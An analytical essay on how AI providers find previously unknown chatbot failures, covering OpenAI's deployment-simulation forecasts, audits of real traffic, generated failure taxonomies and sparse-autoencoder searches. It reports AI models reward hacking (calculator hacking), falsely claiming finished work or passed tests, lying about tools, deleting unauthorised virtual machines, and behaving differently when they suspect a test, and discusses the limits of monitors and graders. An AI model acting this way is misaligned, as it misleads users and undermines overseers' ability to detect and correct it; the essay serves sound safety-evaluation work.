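The post doesn't give s, the share of conversations in which users' moods worsen. If s is 5%, the search can reach about 9.5% of violations. To reach half of them, s would have to be a third. The violations that upset people may well be worse than average, which is a good reason to read these conversations first, but a company that read only these would miss many other violations.

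### Failures that leave the user content

Users liked the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in OpenAI's A/B tests, so a search for conversations in which the user's mood worsened would probably have missed much of its flattery. Allan Brooks had little reason to be annoyed with ChatGPT while he believed in his mathematical formula. The search would presumably have found his messages easily once he realised the truth, but that was after weeks of delusion. If ChatGPT falsely tells a user that it sent an email, the user will complain only after finding out, and perhaps not in the same conversation.

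Sheahan writes that the judges also found some problems that the users apparently had not noticed. A judge can find these because it looks for any cause of the change in the user's mood, but it only examines a conversation if that mood worsened or seemed to. In one case, which Sheahan calls a fortunate catch, a user asked ChatGPT to rewrite increasingly desperate messages asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judge examined the conversation only because it took the distress in those messages to be the user's own.

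Most of the published examples also broke rules that OpenAI already had. Four of the seven violated the Model Spec, the Excel macro was a minor violation, and the repeated questions were borderline. The gift card messages probably didn't violate the Model Spec, but they fell under OpenAI's separate rules for users. The examples are therefore weak evidence that the search finds failures nobody had thought to prohibit.

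The audits are better evidence that open-ended discovery finds failures nobody was counting. The Model Spec requires ChatGPT to be honest, but honesty covers a very wide range of behaviour, and a provider can't measure false promises of background work until someone defines them as a category.

The clusters also reproduced some known differences between models. GPT-5 had more problems with conversational tone than GPT-4o but made fewer untrue statements, and GPT-5.1 followed instructions better than GPT-5. These findings matched public comments and OpenAI's release notes. Sheahan treats the match as a sanity check. It suggests that the judges respond to real differences, but it can't show how many unfamiliar differences they missed.

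The quality of the judge matters a lot. OpenAI compared three of its models as judges on conversations from real traffic and red-teaming, which human experts had labelled. Each judge rated the severity of any problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closest to the experts', followed by o3's and then o1's. Their F1 scores were in the same order, mainly because the better judges had higher recall. Sheahan concludes that o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of audit. The test set contained a higher proportion of problems than ordinary traffic, so a smaller share of a judge's flags would be correct in real use.

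### Replaying conversations through an unreleased model

A search of users' reactions can't find a failure until it has affected somebody. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, present a way to look earlier. Their method, which OpenAI published in June 2026, has five steps:

1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with a model already in use. It keeps each conversation up to and including that message (the "prefix") and removes everything after it.
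2. The unreleased model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misalignment that OpenAI has not seen before.
4. OpenAI adds any important new kinds to its taxonomy and fixes a grader for every category. A grader is a language model with a fixed prompt that labels replies for one category. The share of replies it marks is the forecast for that category.
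5. After the release, OpenAI runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the results with the forecasts. It also audits the real traffic for kinds of failure that the taxonomy missed.

The audits sample conversations at random, so they can pick up a failure even if it resembles no listed harm and upset no one. The auditor names failures without a preset list, and graders then use fixed categories to produce rates that OpenAI can compare before and after a release. Replaying stored conversations with a new model can also reveal failures that the model introduces, which a search of the old logs could not find.

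The taxonomy has 20 categories. Eleven concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment, self-harm and the reinforcement of delusions. The other nine concern misalignment and include lying about tools, concealing uncertainty and claiming to have finished a task, such as sending an email, without doing it. The grader for false claims of task completion flagged about 259 of every 100,000 replies in GPT-5.4's real traffic, roughly four times as many as the harassment grader.

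Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. All four were "Thinking" models, which reason in writing before they answer. The sample excludes ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A failure that occurred only with uploaded spreadsheets would therefore not appear in it.

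In the simulation, the new model writes only one reply per conversation, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. If a new model tended to draw users into a delusion over many exchanges, the simulation would show only one step of that process, in a conversation the new model had not shaped. The researchers found no meaningful improvement in their estimates when they simulated several turns. This is reassuring about the rates of the behaviours they tracked, but less so about a gradual failure that none of their categories covered.

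Replayed conversations have another advantage over invented test prompts, which models often recognise as tests and may answer more carefully. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it classified 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real ones and at least 98.9% for the conventional tests they tried.

### Forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers fixed their final forecasts for GPT-5.4 after its release but before they looked at the results from its real traffic. The table gives some of them, in cases per 100,000 replies:

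| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| False claims of background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

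The simulation in OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools about three times as often as GPT-5.2. The median error across the models studied was a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 might produce a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

Before looking at the results, Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would do better than assuming no change from GPT-5.2. The results did not support this. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but that comparison favours the simulation because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories.

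The simulation outperformed OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Across three releases, the content categories that both methods covered had 13 large changes. The simulation got the direction right for 12 and the usual tests for 7. Three of the usual tests' six misses were ties in the extremism category, where every model had a perfect score. Without that category, the simulation has a smaller but still useful lead, with 9 out of 10 correct compared with 7 for the usual tests.

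### Calculator hacking

The largest error in the table concerns the only significant new misalignment the researchers know of in ChatGPT traffic from this period. It appeared with GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The model used its browser tool as a calculator but behaved as though it had searched the web.

Suppose a user asks what 17 monthly payments of $243 add up to. The model enters "17 × 243" into the browser tool, gets 4,131, and presents the answer as if it came from a search. The answer is correct and the user has no reason to be upset, so an audit that looks for conversations where the user's mood worsens would probably miss this one. A harm classifier wouldn't flag it either.

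OpenAI classes calculator hacking as a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn its training reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Training may have rewarded GPT-5.1 for using the search tool whether or not the search was useful, but this is only an inference from the label, since neither the paper nor OpenAI's summary identifies the reward responsible. Calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study.

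The researchers report that their auditor, run on a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have revealed the behaviour before release. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* lists this among its key points as uncovering hidden misbehaviour. But the detection was retrospective, made when GPT-5.1 had long been in public use. Researchers who know what an auditor should find can adjust it, even unintentionally, until it finds it. The paper doesn't give the prompt or explain how the auditor groups individual cases into types, so readers can't judge how much this affected the result.

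Williams and colleagues call the result encouraging but "limited positive evidence about sensitivity", because it rests on one relatively common behaviour. An auditor that detects this behaviour may still miss a failure a hundred times rarer.

For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000 replies, but graders found 35.2 in real traffic, 21 times as many. The simulation predicted a fall from GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0, but the rate rose, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate.

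To find the cause of the errors, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. This removed any difference in what users asked, but the largest errors remained. The researchers attribute these errors mainly to differences between the simulation and the real service, probably in the software used to generate replies, and say they have since fixed that problem. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the real service, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

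An error like this also affects the search for new behaviours. A behaviour would appear three or four times in 200,000 simulated replies at the forecast rate, but about 70 times in the same number of real replies at the observed rate. An auditor that needs ten examples to recognise a pattern would find the behaviour in real traffic but miss it in the simulation. Failures that involve tools seem particularly prone to this error, because a simulation has to reproduce the tools as well as the conversation.

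### Zero new behaviours and the rule of three

Williams and colleagues also predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at or above a rate of about 0.003%. To test this, they audited about 700,000 real conversations from two weeks in March 2026. The paper's appendix outlines the procedure. After the auditor proposes new types, a separate review uses a prewritten rubric to decide whether each one fits an existing category. The researchers then write a grader for each type that passes and count its cases.

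No new type emerged, which is consistent with the prediction. The sample size and what the auditor can recognise limit how much this result can rule out.

If a behaviour occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance that N random conversations contain no case of it is (1 − p)ᴺ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with finding nothing:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln 0.05 / N ≈ 3 / N

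If an auditor finds no cases in 700,000 conversations, the statistical rule of three gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below 3 / 700,000, or about 0.0004%, provided that the auditor would have recognised even one case.

The researchers used a less demanding assumption, that the auditor will always notice a type that appears at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new types and wanted at most a 5% chance that any type above the threshold would appear fewer than ten times, which leaves 0.5% for each type. To meet that limit, a type must average about 20 cases per sample. The threshold is therefore about 20 / 700,000, or 0.00286%, nearly seven times the figure from the rule of three.

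Neither calculation protects against an auditor that doesn't recognise a failure. Let r be the share of a behaviour's cases that the auditor recognises. The rule of three then becomes

p ≈ 3 / (r × N)

With r at 10%, the upper limit for 700,000 conversations rises to about 0.004%, and with r at zero there is no limit. An auditor that classifies flattery or a confident tone as good service may well miss every case of it, however many conversations it reads. The calculator hacking result suggests that r was above zero for one behaviour, but the calculation depends on r being high for behaviours that nobody has seen.

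ChatGPT's mentions of goblins rose with GPT-5.1 and again with GPT-5.4. The researchers studied both models, but the paper names calculator hacking as the only significant new misalignment. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because the auditor was looking for misalignment and mentioning goblins hardly counts. But OpenAI also wanted to know about the goblins, and searching for misalignment was the wrong way to find them.

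A rate just below the threshold can also mean many cases. If ChatGPT wrote a billion replies a day, a new failure could occur more than 28,000 times a day without contradicting the prediction. OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million.

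Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more heavily from conversations where misalignment is likely, then correct the estimates for the uneven sampling. This should work well for rare forms of known failures. For an unknown failure, though, auditors would have to guess which conversations are likely to produce it, and a wrong guess would make it harder to find.

### Replaying WildChat

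Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in about 100,000 WildChat conversations. They then applied graders for 19 categories and compared the results with rates from real ChatGPT traffic.

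The old WildChat conversations were a rough but useful substitute for recent ChatGPT conversations. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with the recent conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would behave better, they were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

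GPT-5.1 also produced calculator hacking on WildChat prompts, at a rate similar to that in its real traffic. People had written those prompts at least a year and a half before OpenAI released the model, so old conversations can bring out a new failure. But Sheahan and Carroll already had a grader for calculator hacking, and the experiment didn't test whether an outsider without one would have noticed the behaviour in the first place.

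WildChat was much less useful for failures connected with tools and long tasks. Errors in the six such categories the researchers picked out were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. This is unsurprising, given that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contained at most two user messages. Calculator hacking is one of the six, so its good match for GPT-5.1 is not typical of the group.

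OpenAI's graders use a model's private reasoning to judge misalignment, but outsiders usually can't read it. Without that reasoning, the average error for misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect from a confident answer alone.

Sheahan and Carroll also tried judging without a taxonomy. They collected replies from 15 models from four companies to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it judged misaligned in each reply. GPT-5.4 described every issue it flagged, and these descriptions could in principle reveal new types of failure. But the researchers used the results to rank the models by how often GPT-5.4 flagged their replies, and did not report what kinds of issues it found.

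The ranking closely matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, with a rank correlation of 0.97 across the 11 models that appeared in both. One explanation is that ordinary chats reveal something about how a model behaves in dangerous situations. Sheahan and Carroll note that common faults, such as made-up facts, could instead explain both rankings. They also warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

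### Searches for new behaviour since GPT-5.4

OpenAI has since used deployment simulation before a release. According to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), staff replayed GPT-5.5 conversations through GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, and searched for new classes of misaligned behaviour. They found none and saw no calculator hacking.

This is a fairer test of the method than the retrospective one, since nobody knew beforehand what the audit would find. But the card's account of the audit omits the number of conversations covered and the auditor's performance on known failures, so readers can't calculate an upper limit like the one for GPT-5.4. The absence of calculator hacking is good news, though the simulation of GPT-5.4 had also suggested that the behaviour was almost gone.

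OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation too much. A frozen grader makes rates comparable only while the rest of the process stays the same. OpenAI would have needed to keep running the old process alongside the improved one.

The same card describes a simulation of the coding agent Codex, based on employees' use of it. Coding agents run commands and change files, so running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the damage that the researchers want to predict. Another model therefore simulates the results of its commands, using a copy of the code and a database of earlier results. In the original study, a judge compared a real recording with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time when the simulator had these resources, and 11.6% of the time when it didn't.

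GPT-5.6 Sol took more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to than GPT-5.5 did. In one example from OpenAI's internal monitoring, a user authorised it to delete three virtual machines. When it could not find them, it chose three others without asking and shut down the work running on them. Destructive action was already a familiar type of failure by then, and the card does not present it as new, although a user would certainly be surprised by it.

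OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation on 54,218 internal Codex tasks, in which Astra received 34 flags for severe misalignment and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. OpenAI had raised the number of misalignment categories it tracks in this traffic from 6 to 11 "to be more comprehensive". The card doesn't explain whether the extra categories came from an open-ended audit, from incidents or from staff discussions. Its account of the simulation covers only tracked categories and doesn't mention a search for new ones.

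OpenAI identified at least one new concern through an incident. It began developing tests for unwanted communication between agents after its own agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. Those agents were working on difficult hacking problems, which look nothing like the ChatGPT conversations OpenAI had been replaying, so even a perfect audit of those conversations would have missed this behavior.

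Astra may also be harder to audit by replay. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. If Astra behaves better when it suspects a test, replays will understate its failures. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model expressed this suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol, so expressed suspicion probably doesn't explain its better result.

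Unexpressed suspicion is harder to rule out. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain evidence of misbehaviour. Graders that rely on that reasoning could therefore miss more cases, and auditors looking for unfamiliar failures would have fewer clues.

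## Failure categories generated automatically from logs

An open-ended audit such as OpenAI's has to group individual cases into new types of failure, and other researchers have published detailed methods for doing this. In some methods, such as the one in Gupta and colleagues' study of robot and dashcam failures, a language model reads examples, proposes categories, and then merges and corrects them. Other methods use a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that breaks a model's internal representation of a text into thousands of features, which a language model then labels.

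### From agent traces to failure codes

*Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) presents AdaMAST, a method that generates a separate failure taxonomy for each AI agent system. It works from traces, which are step-by-step records of what the agents wrote, which tools they called and what the tools returned. No human labels the traces or writes the categories, which the researchers call codes.

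The researchers set only three broad axes in advance, which sort failures by where an engineer would repair them. System-level codes call for a change to the software around the agents. Role-specific codes call for a change to one agent's job, for example when a checker approves everything. Domain-specific codes call for supplying missing knowledge of the subject.

The method then fills in the axes:

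1. A language model reads a sample of traces and describes the subject, its usual mistakes and the role of each agent. A simple program also looks for signs such as loops, refusals and tool errors.
2. The model proposes codes for each axis in two passes and merges the results. Each code has a name, a definition and a description of the evidence for it.
3. The model removes duplicates across the axes, checks that each code is on the right axis, and looks for gaps.
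4. Four language models independently find errors in five new traces, settle which errors are real, and assign codes to them. If they don't agree well enough, a model merges, adds or redefines codes, and the four try again on other traces, for up to five rounds.

Across 203 taxonomies, the median number of codes fell from 24 to 20 between the first proposals and the final list.

One of these taxonomies came from traces of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, working on software bugs. Its most frequent category, in which the agent runs only some of the tests but reports overall success, applied to 61 of 150 sessions. Another category, in which the agent claims to have changed code or passed tests without doing so, applied to one session. This failure is similar to a chatbot falsely claiming to have sent an email, but here the trace records whether the agent ran the command.

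The agreement test in the fourth step requires an average kappa of at least 0.75. Cemri and colleagues acknowledge that agreement shows only that models can apply the codes consistently, since four models may agree on a bad code. Kappa is also calculated for broad areas of failure, so two models can agree on the area while choosing different codes. The test requires coverage of at least 0.70 as well. If coverage means the share of errors that received a code, a taxonomy could pass with 30% of errors uncoded.

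### Expert labels and a fixed list of 14 codes

To check the codes against people's judgments, the researchers used TRAIL, a set of 117 agent traces that four software engineers had labelled with 20 handwritten categories. AdaMAST generated 29 codes without using those labels. Four language models then labelled the traces once with each list, using the same prompts. Their agreement with the engineers (kappa) was 0.516 with the handwritten categories and 0.682 with the generated codes. It rose to 0.725 when the models had to cite evidence and discuss their answers.

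The generated codes did better than a fixed, handwritten list on the same data, even though the engineers had used that list. However, the comparison covers only three broad areas (reasoning, planning and system failures). At the level of TRAIL's 20 categories, kappa was about 0.34. The comparison also counted a failure even if only one of the four models marked it. When at least two models had to mark it, the generated codes' kappa fell to 0.500, and the researchers don't report the matching figure for the handwritten list.

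The test also provides little evidence about discovery. According to a language model that compared the lists, 28 of the 29 codes had a clear counterpart among TRAIL's categories. Six of the codes were narrower forms of "Incorrect Problem Identification", such as confusing two entities or using the wrong date. AdaMAST mostly found known types of failure and divided them more finely, which may well help an engineer who has to fix them.

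Cemri and colleagues also tested whether the codes helped agents do better work. They compared them with MAST, an earlier list of 14 failure types that researchers had drawn from hundreds of annotated traces:

| Task | No code list | MAST | Generated codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving 655 olympiad problems after an automated redesign of the agents | 87.9% | 89.5% | 91.9% |
| Fixing software bugs with Claude Code (150 attempts) | 64.0% | 67.3% | 70.7% |
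| Fixing software bugs with SWE-agent (50 attempts) | 60% | 68% | 70% |
| Choosing the best of five attempts by the agent Terminus 2 | 71.2% | 68.5% | 73.0% |

The generated codes came first each time, but some of their leads over MAST are tiny, such as 35 bugs against 34 with SWE-agent. The olympiad figures come from one redesign run per method. In the last row, codes generated for olympiad problems scored 74.2%, slightly better than codes generated for the task itself, so the content of the codes probably mattered less than the selection software around them.

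Another experiment suggests caution in applying any list of failures. Models had to predict whether an agent's run had succeeded. When a model had to check the run against every code first, its balanced accuracy on maths problems dropped by 13 to 24 percentage points. It found real flaws in the intermediate steps and then predicted failure even for runs that had succeeded. A provider that searches its chats this way could get many false alarms.

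### Collecting cases that fit no category

A provider may prefer to keep its existing taxonomy and look for new categories only among cases the taxonomy doesn't cover. Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a similar procedure in *RankJudge* to prepare a test for language models that judge conversations. They started with failure types from earlier research, then gave Gemini 3.1 Pro sample dialogues from the benchmarks MT-Bench and MT-Bench 101. They asked the model whether the taxonomy already covered each case and, if not, what new type would describe the failure. The researchers reviewed the proposals and merged or dropped those that overlapped.

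The final taxonomy has seven types:

- contradicting an earlier answer
- evading the question
- burying the answer in a muddled reply
- inventing an answer
- forgetting an earlier instruction
- failing to ask what an ambiguous question means
- refusing unnecessarily

This approach is useful for log mining because counts for the existing categories remain comparable, and the leftover cases can reveal missing categories. But it only works if the model leaves unfamiliar cases uncategorized. Suppose a log contains 50 false claims to have sent an email, and the model files 45 of them under "inventing an answer". The remaining five may be too few for anyone to notice. General models in the ProGuard study tended to misfile cases this way when the right category was missing. Reading a few cases from each existing category would help catch such errors.

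Tang and colleagues also required every failure type to be plausible for a capable assistant and hard to spot. That requirement suits a test of judges, but a provider searching logs should drop it, because obvious habits such as ChatGPT's mentions of goblins matter too.

Their main experiments ranked 21 judges on synthetic conversations with known flaws, but did not test whether the discovery prompt would recover a failure type removed from the taxonomy. Weaker judges put most of their answers into a single failure category. If a provider used such a model to sort its logs, the largest category might reflect the model's bias toward that category more than the chatbot's failures.

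### How a sparse autoencoder describes text

A language model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers, x. Each number contributes to many concepts, so the list is hard to interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder converts it to a longer list, a, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to reconstruct x from a:

a = f(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂a + b₂

Training adjusts the weights W₁ and W₂ and the offsets b₁ and b₂ to make the error ‖x − x̂‖² small while keeping the vector a sparse. The function f sets many entries of a to zero. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each entry, called a feature, tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of dogs.

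*Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun et al., 2025) uses sparse autoencoder features to compare collections of text. To label a feature, the researchers have a language model describe the difference between ten phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't. They then record whether each feature is active anywhere in a document, and subtract its frequency in one collection from its frequency in the other. For example, if a feature for offering further help appears in 30% of a new model's replies and 10% of the old model's, the difference is 20 percentage points. An analyst can start with the largest differences without guessing what changed.

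Their autoencoder, from the company Goodfire, has 61,521 labelled features learned from the chats in LMSYS-Chat-1M. The features can describe behaviour as well as subject matter. When the researchers searched for a "model stuck in repetitive loop", a conventional text search returned a message about corrupted memory, while the autoencoder found a text that kept repeating the same French words. A search like Clio's, which often groups conversations by what users asked for, could easily miss that distinction.

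Jiang and colleagues tested the method on a planted pattern. They mixed a few artificial texts into a collection of ordinary ones, including Croatian texts full of emojis and discussions of baseball rules in slang. To find features that unexpectedly occurred together, they used normalised pointwise mutual information, where p(i) is the share of documents with feature i and p(i, j) is the share with both:

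NPMI = ln[p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j))] / (−ln p(i, j))

A score of 0 means that two features occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 means that they always occur together. If 3% of documents contain one feature, 2% contain the other and 1.5% contain both, the score is about 0.77. The researchers kept high-scoring pairs whose labels had little in common, because features with related labels, such as "dog" and "pet", are expected to occur together.

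The method recovered the planted patterns. A language model that read the texts directly found them in some runs and missed them in others when only the order of the texts changed. The method's result is good evidence that it can recover such patterns, although the researchers knew which pairs to look for. An analyst who didn't would have a harder time, since 61,521 features form about 1.9 billion pairs.

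### An odd phrase and votes against refusals

In the same search, the researchers found a behaviour they had not been looking for. In 10,000 examples used to train Tulu 3, an open language model, features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompts tended to occur with a feature for "hope" in the answers. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to maths problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct".

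They then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts. It had learned to use the phrase, especially when answering multi-part problems that featured a character, and sometimes when answering coding questions. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model, never used it. The language model the researchers used for comparison had not detected the pattern in the training data.

The people who made the data already knew about the phrase, because they had told another model to include it. But a list of harms would be unlikely to include it, and the experiment on new prompts confirmed that the pattern affected the trained model. The search covered training data rather than a chatbot's logs, though a provider could apply the same method to either.

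In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected patterns in people's votes, including votes from LMArena, where users compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. They turned each answer into a list of numbers, subtracted one list from the other, and trained an autoencoder on the differences. It had 32 features, about four of which were active for each pair. GPT-5 described each feature after reading five pairs that strongly activated it. Another model then used each description to label 300 other pairs, and the researchers kept the description only if those labels correlated with the feature.

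Finally, they estimated how each feature affected the votes:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α + βz + γℓ))

Here z is the feature's value for the pair, ℓ is the difference in length between the answers, and β is the feature's effect after accounting for length.

Refusing had the largest effect on LMArena votes, reducing an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the pairs with the strongest refusal scores, the losing answer had correctly refused a toxic request, and the winning one was often unsafe. The researchers then reversed the votes on 1,000 such pairs and used the data to train a model that scores answers. Its accuracy rose from 8.9% to 46.2% on a safety test where guessing would score 25%, and its other scores did not clearly change. This is strong evidence that the problem in the data was real.

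Movva and colleagues note that another group had already found that many votes on the site conflicted with safety, and that earlier research had linked training on this data to less safe models. They added a way to trace the problem to particular votes without specifying it in advance.

Three outside researchers reviewed 47 features that predicted votes and found all of them interpretable and 41 helpful. In another dataset, annotators had explained their choices, and a language model matched 60.4% of those explanations to at least one of the pair's four active features. It also matched 33.3% to four inactive features chosen at random, so its matching was probably lenient or some feature descriptions were very broad.

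Even an accurate description can mislead. In the same dataset, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. The examples suggest that the annotators disliked this advice because it had nothing to do with the question, rather than because they didn't care about the environment.

With only 32 features, this method is better suited to common patterns than to rare failures. A fault in one of every 5,000 answers is unlikely to get its own feature. The researchers also tried to exclude maths and coding questions, partly because the numerical representation they used for text probably doesn't capture whether an answer is correct.

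### Why there may be no single correct taxonomy

Autoencoders start training from random weights, and different starting weights can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on part of Llama 3 8B and found that only 30% of the features were shared between runs.

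In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. On average, a feature from one run had a close match in about 75% of the other 95 runs. Many features had matches in nearly every run, while a smaller group had matches in almost none. The two studies used different models and numbers of features, so the gap between 30% and 75% is hard to interpret.

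The unstable features were active on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for the stable ones, and removing them made little difference to GPT-2's predictions. Many responded to punctuation or fragments of words. Their instability is therefore less of a concern for a broad comparison of two datasets than for a search for new failures, which may also be rare at first. However, neither study tested whether features for chatbot failures are stable.

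A provider can keep the features the same from month to month by training one autoencoder and reusing it. The features then become a predefined list, though one with tens of thousands of entries that nobody had to write.

Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features from each run, taken together, covered much the same region of GPT-2's internal representations, but the runs divided that region differently. Similarly, one person can describe a position on a map by its distance north and east, and another by its distance northeast and northwest. Both descriptions are accurate, though they share no directions.

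Failures can also fit more than one category. If a chatbot falsely claims to have sent an email, the failure could belong under dishonesty, because of what it told the user, or under tool errors, because the email system was unavailable. A team that trains the model might prefer the first category, and a team that maintains the software might prefer the second. Cemri and colleagues likewise reject the idea that their method has to recover a hidden correct taxonomy. If they are right, a generated list can differ from an expert's and still be useful, as long as people can apply it consistently and use it to fix something.

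A method that produced a very different list each time would still be worrying. Cemri and colleagues compared taxonomies generated for six kinds of task. They scored each pair by dividing the number of codes the two lists shared by the number of distinct codes across both. The average score was 0.14, about what two lists of 20 codes would get if they had five in common (5 / 35).

The researchers take this as evidence that the codes adapt to each task. But they don't report how much the lists overlap when the method is run several times on the same traces, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the tasks. If repeat runs scored 0.9, the codes would clearly be adapting, but if they scored only 0.2, most of the difference could be chance.

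### How a model's expectations narrow the search

For its system-level and domain-specific codes, AdaMAST has a model predict failures, then looks for evidence in individual traces and keeps only the codes it can support. This removes wrong predictions but can't add failures the model didn't predict. The later agreement test gives AdaMAST another chance to find those, because its four models look for errors before they assign codes. But they are also language models and may miss the same failures.

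In the researchers' comparison, the system-level codes for science questions completely matched those for a simulated marketplace. Both systems may have had the same faults, such as running out of context or ignoring the required format, or the model's expectations may have been strong enough to produce the same codes for both. Role-specific codes should be less affected by these expectations, because the method infers the agents' roles from the traces.

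A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a model to classify failures, which helps it find something like the goblins. It could show a feature for fantasy creatures becoming more frequent between two versions of ChatGPT, even if nobody had classed it as misconduct. But it can detect only the features it learned from its training text, and a language model still has to label them. Goodfire had removed many harmful features from the autoencoder that Jiang and colleagues used, so it may be a poor choice for finding harmful chats. It also accepted only texts shorter than 2,048 tokens, which rules out long conversations like Allan Brooks's.

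None of these studies tested generated categories against a fixed failure list on the same deployed chats. Cemri and colleagues made such a comparison, but on agent traces from benchmarks. Movva and colleagues used real people's votes, but compared their autoencoder with another method without a preset list. The autoencoder found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as the other method. This helps in choosing between open-ended methods but doesn't show whether either would beat a harm taxonomy.

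A provider with stored chats could make the missing comparison between predefined and generated categories. It could generate categories from half of the chats, apply both lists to the other half, and have reviewers check each flag without knowing which list produced it. Reviewers would also need to read a random sample of chats that neither list flagged.
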